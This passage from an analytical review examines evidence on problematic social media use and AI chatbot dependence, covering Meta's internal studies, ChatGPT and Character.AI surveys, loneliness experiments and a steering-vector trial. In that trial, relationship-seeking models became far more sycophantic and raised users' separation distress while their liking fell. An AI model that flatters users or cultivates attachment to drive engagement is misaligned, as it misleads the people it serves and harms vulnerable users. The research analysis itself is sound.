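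The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to documents described in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less than* (Stanciuc, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because the experiment enrolled adults and used limits that were hard to override. But low use of a weaker tool is poor evidence that people don't want help. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-form video, so the 31% may not describe social media in 2026.

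### Whether cutting down makes people feel better

People in both treatment groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they intended. The payments raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Well-being rose by 0.04 with the time limits, but this could have been due to chance. In another experiment, published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues had people stay off Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks and found an improvement of about 0.05.

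Effects this small don't rule out serious harm to a minority. If 5% of participants improved by one standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, the average would also rise by 0.05 standard deviations.

In 2020, Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. In court filings covered by Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), American school districts allege that Meta then shut the research down. However, the participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, and Ernala and colleagues warn that people who think social media is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting because they expect to. Such experiments need to record participants' beliefs about social media as well as their moods,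 although asking about those beliefs beforehand may strengthen the expectation.

### Meta's case against calling it addiction

Meta accepts that some people use its products in ways that cause them problems, but it rejects the word "addiction". Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told a Los Angeles court in February 2026 that problematic use means "using something more than you feel good about" and differs from clinical addiction, according to Duffy in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. In March, the jury in that case found Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, liable.

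In a separate case brought by 29 states, Meta argued that it could not have been false to deny that its platforms were addictive, because the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5 and ICD-11, do not list social media addiction. The judge was not persuaded, because the DSM-5 dates from 2013 and an ordinary reader could take the denial to mean that the platforms' design does not cause compulsive use, whatever the manuals list. The ruling moved the case towards trial without deciding whether the platforms are addictive. Meta and the states later settled for $17 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social* (Associated Press, 2026).

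Meta's argument about measurement is stronger. A leaked internal study estimated that 12.5% of Facebook's users worldwide, and about 10% of those in the United States, had problematic use, according to The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*. The American figure is more than three times the 3.1% that Cheng and colleagues published. Meta's head of research replied in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the industry had no established definition of problematic use and that the leaked study had defined it as broadly as possible. Asking about guilt, for example, brings in people who feel bad about their use but suffer no other harm.

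Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, cites a much higher figure from court filings. It says they show that a 2018 survey of 20,000 American users found mild addiction in 55% and severe addiction in 3.1%, or 58% in total. The date, sample size and 3.1% all match the survey by Cheng and colleagues, who declined to use the word "addiction" and described their definition as broad. The group's "severe" cases therefore appear to be the same people the researchers counted as having problems, and the researchers considered that count an upper estimate.

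Meta also published notes on the leaked study. It pointed out that asking, for example, how often people find it difficult to manage their time on Facebook presumes that they have some difficulty. People who report poor sleep may be awake because of Facebook, or they may use Facebook because they can't sleep. Meta added that the study looked for behaviours that correlate with reported problems and did not aim to build a predictive model.

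These objections make any single prevalence figure doubtful, but they don't show that the problem is imaginary. In 2018, Meta's researchers noted that Facebook addiction had no medical definition and proposed an audit of which features led to use that people found hard to control despite harm to their lives. Their list included autoplay, notifications about likes, and endless scrolling. Duffy reports that the planning documents mentioned lost engagement as a possible downside and that the company never carried out the audit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later answered "Yes" when lawyers asked whether the company knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

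## Whether heavy chatbot use goes with loneliness and dependence

In November 2024, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users and matched their answers to usage records, much as Facebook had done six years earlier. Later studies have covered ChatGPT, Character.AI and chatbots in general. Together, these studies suggest that heavy use is only loosely associated with loneliness and dependence, and that what people use a chatbot for is more informative than how long they use it.

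### Total time

For the 2024 study, Phang and colleagues compared two groups of users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The "power users" had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. The researchers ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, and 1,743 power users and 2,333 people from the comparison group answered a short survey.

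The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. Power users also reported slightly more distress when ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. The comparison group relied on ChatGPT slightly more for information and casual conversation.

The classifiers generally found more emotional content in power users' conversations, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of it. So few people would have little effect on an average, which may be why the survey averages were so close.

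The researchers chose these groups because they expected heavy use and emotional use to go together. Comparing extreme users with a random sample should make such a link easy to find, so the small survey differences are notable. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so heavy users who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones might never have seen the questions.

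In the companion study, the four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Fang, Liu and colleagues' revised account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

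In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations on the platform, Phang and colleagues found that most of their classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People on the platform chose when to speak and when to type, so the difference may reflect a preference for talking aloud about personal matters rather than an emotional effect of voice. When researchers made that choice for participants in the trial, they found no significant harm or benefit.

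Phang and colleagues also report that, among people in the trial who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, voice went with better well-being. Comparing people with equal usage weakens the evidence that voice helped, because the chatbot they were assigned could itself have affected how long they used it. If an engaging voice kept mildly lonely people talking for 20 minutes while only very lonely people typed for that long, the voice users would look better off even if voice had done nothing for them.

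Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. This result is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for participants' starting scores, which matters because someone who began the trial one point lonelier than another participant tended to finish about 0.88 points lonelier. But the adjustment can't account for events during the month. A participant whose partner left in the second week would probably have talked to the chatbot more and finished the trial lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little.

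The trial also covered a narrow range of use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, far below Dana's three hours a night. The trial therefore can't show whether the association grows, levels off or reverses at the longer hours of use some companion users report.

Loneliness fell on average over the four weeks. But every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused the drop or people would have felt less lonely anyway.

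### Frequency and session length

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that dependence was most strongly linked to how often people used chatbots. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, asking them to define AI dependence in their own words and then say whether they felt dependent. Their answers correlated with frequency of use at 0.53. The 74 people who agreed that they were dependent had a median frequency of five on a seven-point scale, compared with three for everyone else.

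Growth in use had a weaker correlation of 0.35. Session length did not make the researchers' list of notable differences, but it could still have had a modest link with dependence. To make the list, a measure's correlation with self-described dependence had to be significant after a strict correction for 80 tests, which requires a correlation of about 0.2 in a sample this size. The measure also had to differ between the two groups by at least 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in time spent that Facebook found between people with and without problematic use.

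OpenAI prefers return visits to time spent as a measure of success. But in this survey, self-described dependence was more closely linked to how often people used chatbots than to how long they used them, so a company can't assume that return visits are a safe alternative to time spent.

The dependence in this survey was mostly practical, though. Participants associated it with constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing abilities they no longer exercised. When asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, people who called themselves dependent gave a median answer of two out of five, compared with one among other participants. A median of two still suggests that most of the self-described dependent users did not see this as a reason for using chatbots.

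Frequency of use and self-described dependence may also overlap in meaning, much as engagement and scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale do. Someone who opens a chatbot 20 times a day may say "I'm dependent on it" partly to mean "I use it constantly." Researchers could avoid much of this problem by measuring frequency from logs and asking users about harm to sleep, work or relationships.

### Companionship use

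What people want from a chatbot seems to be a better indicator of their well-being than how much they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Participants answered six questions about well-being, covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The researchers also measured "intensity", a score that combines daily time spent with chatbots and answers to questions about routine and feelings, such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

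Users with higher intensity scores reported higher well-being, by about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of intensity. The intensity score is based partly on whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots. People who feel good about themselves may be more likely to say they are proud, which could account for part of the link. A usage log would record daily time but not pride, so a company that looked only at hours might not find the same association.

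People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported well-being 0.48 points lower than others who used it as intensively. That is a little over a third of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of answers in a later survey of the same platform. Two other measures of companionship use showed the same pattern. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers used people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots, and people with a higher share of companionship sessions in their chat histories also reported lower well-being.

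The three measures differ widely on how common companionship is. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Of the 237 people who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship, so a company using this definition would flag almost everyone. Some of these conversations were role-play, and it may be hard to distinguish someone writing a love story with a character from someone in love with one.

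Well-being was about the same for heavy and light users who came mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger at higher intensity, with an interaction coefficient of −0.31. This coefficient is the difference between companionship users and other users in how well-being changed with intensity. For each standard deviation of intensity, well-being rose by 0.30 points among other users, so the change among companionship users was −0.01. The gap between the groups grew from about 0.09 points among light users to 0.71 among heavy ones because, among people with other purposes, heavy users reported higher well-being than light users.

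This pattern depends on how the researchers identified companionship use. It appeared when they used participants' stated main purpose, but only about 133 participants chose companionship. It did not appear when they used written descriptions, and when they used chat histories it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

The size of people's social networks also had almost no association with how intensely they used Character.AI (0.01), though people with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to use it for companionship. If 12% of people with an average-sized network used it for companionship, about 15% of people with a network one standard deviation smaller would. Single people used Character.AI less intensely than people in relationships did.

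Social network size had a much stronger association with well-being. Each standard deviation in network size was associated with a difference of about half a point in well-being, as large as the gap between companionship users and others. When the researchers controlled for network size instead of intensity, the companionship gap shrank to 0.22 points. Some of the apparent effect of companionship use may therefore reflect having fewer friends.

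Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. The survey measured chatbot companionship and well-being at the same time, so it can't show that either changed the other. The link between companionship and low well-being was also no stronger among people with few friends. Companionship did not appear to make up for a lack of friends or to harm isolated people more than others.

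### Self-disclosure

Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot had lower well-being only if they came mainly for companionship. In that group, each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure went with well-being about 0.30 points lower. Among people who came mainly for other purposes, it went with slightly higher well-being, by 0.08 points. Unlike intensity, self-disclosure distinguished companionship users with lower well-being from those with higher well-being.

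The evidence is tentative because it again rests on about 133 people. When the researchers identified companionship from written descriptions, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance. The questionnaire also measured how open people felt they could be, not what they had told a character, so someone who used a chatbot mostly to plan a fantasy novel could still strongly agree that it is easier to confide in one.

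Among the donated conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Conversations with low self-disclosure were more often about philosophy, work or difficulties with learning. These figures can't be applied to Character.AI's users as a whole, because they come only from people willing to give researchers their chats. They also depend on how a language model sorted the topics.

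To use disclosure as a warning sign, a company would have to analyse what people write, which is more intrusive than counting sessions. It would also risk treating a healthy conversation as a problem. For example, a user who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may be rehearsing what to say to a sister the next day.

### Expressed attachment

Attachment is clearly associated with dependence, partly because the two are hard to measure separately. In the four-week trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it were also more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use. But someone who says they would miss a chatbot has already partly answered a question about dependence. The association would be more informative if attachment in the first week predicted lost sleep or cancelled plans in the fourth.

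In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who called themselves dependent were also more likely to say that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings influenced their use (a correlation of 0.35). Dependence had a similar correlation (0.34) with enjoyment of learning more about the chatbot. Both correlations are weaker than the one between dependence and frequency of use, perhaps because so much of the dependence in that survey was practical.

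Seeing a chatbot as human is related to attachment, but it isn't a reliable sign of loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that people with a stronger desire for social connection saw the chatbot as more human, while lonelier people did not. Participants who saw it as more human also reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. A sociable person might therefore speak to a companion chatbot more warmly than a lonely person does.

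### Does the same signal predict who stays and who does worse?

Only one of these studies tested a signal against both retention and later well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

Intensity in the first survey predicted who would stay. Each additional standard deviation of intensity multiplied the odds of continued use by 1.95. About 75% of those who answered the second survey were still users, so this implies a chance of staying of roughly 86% for someone one standard deviation above average and 61% for someone one standard deviation below. Companionship use and self-disclosure did not significantly predict who stayed once the researchers accounted for intensity (odds ratios of 1.03 and 0.85).

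Companionship and openness, which went with lower well-being in the earlier survey, did not by themselves predict retention. Intensity did, but more intense users in that survey reported feeling better. These results count against the idea that vulnerable users are automatically the best customers, though the overlap between vulnerability and retention may be larger than the figures show. The intensity score includes feelings of attachment, such as regret if the chatbots disappeared, so holding intensity constant removes some of the attachment that companionship users feel.

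Over the year, people who had used the chatbots more intensely at the start went on to use them more for companionship and confide in them more, and those who had come mainly for companionship went on to use them more intensely. A company that identified companionship users only at signup would miss people who began using the chatbot that way later.

Intensity was a much weaker predictor of who would do worse. After accounting for well-being in the first survey, the researchers found no significant direct link between early intensity and well-being a year later. They did find a small indirect link. People who used the chatbots intensely at the start tended to use them intensely later, and intense use later went with lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives −0.03, which means that a person one standard deviation above average in early intensity would end the year about 0.03 standard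 deviations lower in well-being through this route, or 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The group's average would fall by the same amount if one person in four lowered one of their six answers by one point. The indirect links for companionship and self-disclosure were −0.02.

By a rough calculation, if one person stayed and another left, guessing that the more intense user stayed would be right about 68% of the time. If two people began with the same well-being, guessing that the more intense user would be worse off a year later would be right only about 52% or 53% of the time. On this evidence, intensity is useful for predicting retention but almost useless for identifying individuals whose well-being will decline.

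Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots take time away from other people. In the second survey, more intense users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. In-person contact accounts for −0.02 of the link between use and well-being, about a quarter of the total, while the remaining direct link is −0.06. Although the direct link is not statistically significant, it is the larger of the two, so the estimates don't support the researchers' conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link.

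The order of events is also uncertain, because the data on later use, time with other people and later well-being all come from the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI, and the model would produce the same pattern as if Character.AI had displaced time with friends. When the researchers simulated use at earlier points in the year, the negative association remained but weakened as those points got closer to the first survey.

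Almost 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. Most had left Prolific, the paid survey site where the researchers had recruited them, so their absence doesn't mean they had stopped using Character.AI. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for differences like these, but it can't account for heavy users who left the study for reasons the first survey didn't measure.

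Participants also had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. This excludes people who left within a month and anyone devoted to a single character, who might be among the most attached. The answers are self-reported, and people may estimate their hours with chatbots or friends no better than Facebook's users estimated their time on the site.

Other studies offer more evidence about causation, but their findings conflict. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four countries, which suggests that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this may then deepen their loneliness. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that regular users who gave up AI assistants for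 two weeks felt less lonely. But Guingrich and Graziano found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health.

### What counts as dependence

On existing scales, the 74 young adults who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent. The survey drew on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale and the emotional dependence scale that Fang and colleagues had adapted for their trial. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* concludes that these scales don't match what young people mean by dependence.

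A student who can no longer start an essay without a chatbot may feel very dependent on it, yet disagree that its absence causes "unbearable emptiness". The scale would correctly classify the student as not emotionally dependent, but it would not measure the problem that worries them. Another student might call themselves dependent the way people say they are dependent on coffee, without any harm that a clinician would recognise. The survey data don't show how many of the 74 resemble each student.

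Addiction researchers have the opposite worry, that such labels cover too many people. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Some researchers measure it by applying the symptoms of substance addiction to chatbot use, which can make ordinary enthusiasm look like a disorder. For example, thinking about a drug all day is a bad sign, but a person may think about a chatbot all day because they are building software with it.

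A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the bonds could be personally meaningful, but the studies did not show that they amounted to psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Twelve is a small number of studies, and their findings do not rule out addiction in some people.

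Both criticisms can be right. An addiction scale may miss someone who relies on a chatbot for too much of their thinking, and still flag a contented user who thinks about a chatbot often. Which signal looks useful to a company depends on the label it chooses. Frequency of use does well at identifying people who call themselves dependent, while companionship use does better at identifying people with low well-being. Neither result shows that the signal would identify people who are losing sleep or withdrawing from friends. A company could ask users about those problems directly, without deciding whether to call them addiction.

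### The signals compared

In the table, "points" refers to the seven-point well-being scale. An odds ratio above 1 means people with more of the signal were more likely to stay.

| Signal | Can a company see it without reading conversations? | What it went with | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | Yes | Worse outcomes in the four-week ChatGPT trial; slightly more attachment among the heaviest voice users | Large samples, but people chose their own hours and the trial covered only light use |
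| Frequency | Yes | Calling oneself dependent (correlation 0.53) | Fairly strong link, but from one self-reported survey and mostly about practical dependence |
| Growth in use | Yes | Calling oneself dependent (0.35) | Moderate link from the same survey |
| Session length | Mostly; typed sessions need estimates | No difference large enough to qualify in the young-adult survey | Very little evidence either way |
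| Intensity score | Only in part, because it includes feelings | Continued use a year later (odds ratio 1.95); higher well-being at one point in time (0.27 points); slightly lower well-being later through continued use (−0.03 standard deviations) | Fairly good for retention, weak for vulnerability |
| Companionship use | No, unless it asks users | Lower well-being (0.48 points by stated purpose); no clear link with continued use (odds ratio 1.03) | Three measures agree on well-being, but the survey can't show cause |
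| Self-disclosure | No, unless it asks users | Lower well-being among companionship users (about 0.30 points); no clear link with continued use (0.85) | Tentative; about 133 people, and not confirmed by a second measure |
| Expressed attachment | No, unless it asks users | More emotional dependence and problematic use | Consistent, but the questions overlap with those used to measure dependence |

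## Whether use causes the harm or vulnerable people use more

People who use Character.AI mainly for companionship report lower well-being than other users, but a survey can't show why. The reason matters to a company deciding whether to limit the hours of someone like Dana. If Dana was lonely before using the chatbot, a limit would take away a comfort, but doing nothing would let the isolation get worse if the chatbot is causing it.

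### How both can be true

Loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of using AI companions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research which found that long-term users often turned to AI companions because they felt lonely, and that continued use could then isolate them further from people offline. According to Stanford HAI, Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", meaning that it eases the desire for company for a while without meeting the underlying need.

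How much such a loop matters depends on the strength of both links. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness leads a person to use an app for *a* more hours a night, and that each extra hour adds *b* points of loneliness. If a breakup adds one point, the person uses the app for *a* more hours, which adds *ab* points, which leads to more use, and so on. The total increase in loneliness is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*), provided that *ab* is between −1 and 1.

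If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the breakup ends up adding 1.11 points, and the loop accounts for only a tenth of the loneliness. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, it adds five points. If the app comforts people, *b* is negative, and with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at −0.2, the breakup adds only 0.91 points. Lonely people use the app more in all three cases, so a survey would find them among the heaviest users. Taking the app away would reduce loneliness in the first two cases and increase it in the third.

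To measure *b*, researchers need to assign use at random, include a group that doesn't use the chatbot, and ask about loneliness both right after a conversation and days later. Dana's case calls for a slightly different experiment, in which some heavy companion users cut down and others carry on, because taking a chatbot away from someone with empty evenings may not simply reverse the effect of giving one to someone with full evenings.

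The effect of loneliness on use is harder to measure, because researchers can't ethically make people lonely for months. Psychologists have tried a milder version by telling people that they were the type to end up alone. According to Guingrich and Graziano, those people then attributed more of a mind to AI agents, but this doesn't show that loneliness makes people spend more time with them.

### Relief after a conversation

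The best evidence that companions help comes from De Freitas, who also led the goodbye experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) begins with an interview in which Replika's chief executive and her investors said people used the app because they were lonely, and it made them less so. App reviews fit this account. Almost 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings than those that didn't (4.7 stars against 4.0). But people the app made lonelier might have deleted it without writing a review.

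The researchers then ran experiments, including one in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale among those who chatted with the AI and by 7.1 among those who chatted with another person. It rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing, who had to put their phones away and sit alone with their thoughts. The YouTube group's drop of 3.1 points narrowly missed statistical significance, and that group had only 37 people, so the experiment is weak evidence that the AI reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they put those people back.

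In another experiment, one group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and reported their loneliness before and after each conversation, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of six points during a conversation. On four of the seven days, people who had just finished chatting were significantly less lonely than the control group.

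The relief doesn't seem to have accumulated. Over the week, loneliness fell by roughly a point a day among the chatbot users and about as fast in the control group. If each conversation reduced loneliness by six points and people began the next day only about one point lower, around five points must have come back overnight. Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, describes the finding as "momentary relief from loneliness", which seems about right. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), though including the dropouts did not change the results.

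A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what caused the relief. All the chatbots used the same OpenAI model but were given different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a businesslike assistant, and did not change significantly with a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People also felt much more "heard" by the companion, and this explained most of its advantage in the researchers' statistical model. A chatbot's manner affects how lonely people feel immediately after using it.

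### A human partner, a journal and word games

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and those who chatted with Sam did no better than those who kept a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a person.

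Students did report less negative feeling after chatting with Sam than after journaling, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to return empathy to a person, and Li suggests that what the chatbot lacked may be the chance to support someone else. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly says that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person. De Freitas's participants felt heard, which may be enough to help for an evening but not over two weeks.

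Some of the human partners' advantages didn't come from being human. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce other people. Li and Dunn don't conclude that chatbots make people lonelier, and Dunn suggests that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students with many potential friends on campus.

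Guingrich and Graziano used an even less social comparison. They had people either talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health among the 155 people who finished. In a survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing after the study ended, some for only a few days, while 22% of the Replika users said they had kept chatting. At the time of the survey, 26 of the 65 players who answered were still playing, and 6 of the 65 Replika users were still chatting. Daily contact with a companion evidently doesn't make everyone a habitual user, at least among people whom researchers paid to start.

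The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, although the difference had disappeared by the third. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger wish as a desire to connect with other people, but it could also mean that the chatbot reminded participants of something they lacked. The survey question was whether they wanted someone to talk to "right now", and a yes would fit either interpretation.

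They also compared 31 Replika users who had signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health conditions, with 47 who did not. The vulnerable users did not report a greater effect on their social lives. But by a rough calculation, a comparison this small would reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than almost any effect in this literature.

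### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. This distinction matters to a subscription business because a user who wants the product may renew even if they no longer like it.

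*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether relationship-seeking AI separates liking from wanting. This kind of AI behaves as if it wants a personal bond with the user. It might express emotions, claim to have had life experiences, gradually reveal more about itself or show that it is invested in the relationship.

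Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of those layers while the model is running. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

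They could then vary the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. The model is very eager for a bond at λ = 1, moderately eager at 0.5, normal at zero, and cold and formal at −1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. A written instruction to be warm would have been easier to undo. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

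Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at λ = −1.5 and 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Most of the results compare everyone given a relationship-seeking version with everyone given a relationship-avoiding one.

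After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. About half of that change came from people rating the relationship-seeking versions lower over time, and the rest came from them rating the cold versions higher. The two were about equally helpful throughout.

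Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This measure of separation distress averaged six points higher with relationship-seeking AI. It rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones, even though people felt less and less understood by the AI. By the end of the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

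The rise in distress came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. By then, "finished this week" meant finished for good, so part of the rise may reflect a change in what the question meant. But participants also had a chance to show attachment through their behaviour. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took longer but paid no more. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session.

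### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each participant's liking and wanting of the AI changed. Both increased for 45% of participants and decreased for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more but want it less, and 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependence may be forming.

The study classified participants only by whether their wanting and liking trended up or down. About 68% wanted the AI more over time and about 41% liked it less, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would have shown both by chance. The actual figure, 23%, is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. It is therefore not by itself evidence of an unusual separation between them.

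The comparison between versions is more informative, because the researchers assigned them at random. They express it as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

"Harm" here means wanting the AI more while liking it less, which few clinicians would treat as an illness. There was one additional person with this pattern for every 23 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, an increase of about 4.3 percentage points. The figure was the same for emotional conversations compared with political ones. For people who had both relationship-seeking AI and emotional conversations, compared with people who had neither, it was one additional person for every 11. Together with the reported odds ratio, that implies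 a rise from about 18% to 27%.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and fell at the highest setting, where people may have found the model's displays of feeling off-putting. The researchers also tested 100 existing models. The median one released in 2025 scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already closer to the peak than to neutral.

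The warm versions brought no lasting benefit and no measurable harm. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04, which could have been due to chance. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect also faded over the month.

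Topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal problems finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. However, the personal-problems group did about as well as people in the single-session trial, while the policy group did better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial, rather than harming them directly. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

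All of this concerns light use. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes over the month, and Dana may spend that long with a chatbot in one night.

### A year of people's own choices

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed people for longer but did not randomly assign them. According to Hedrih, they surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart, and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

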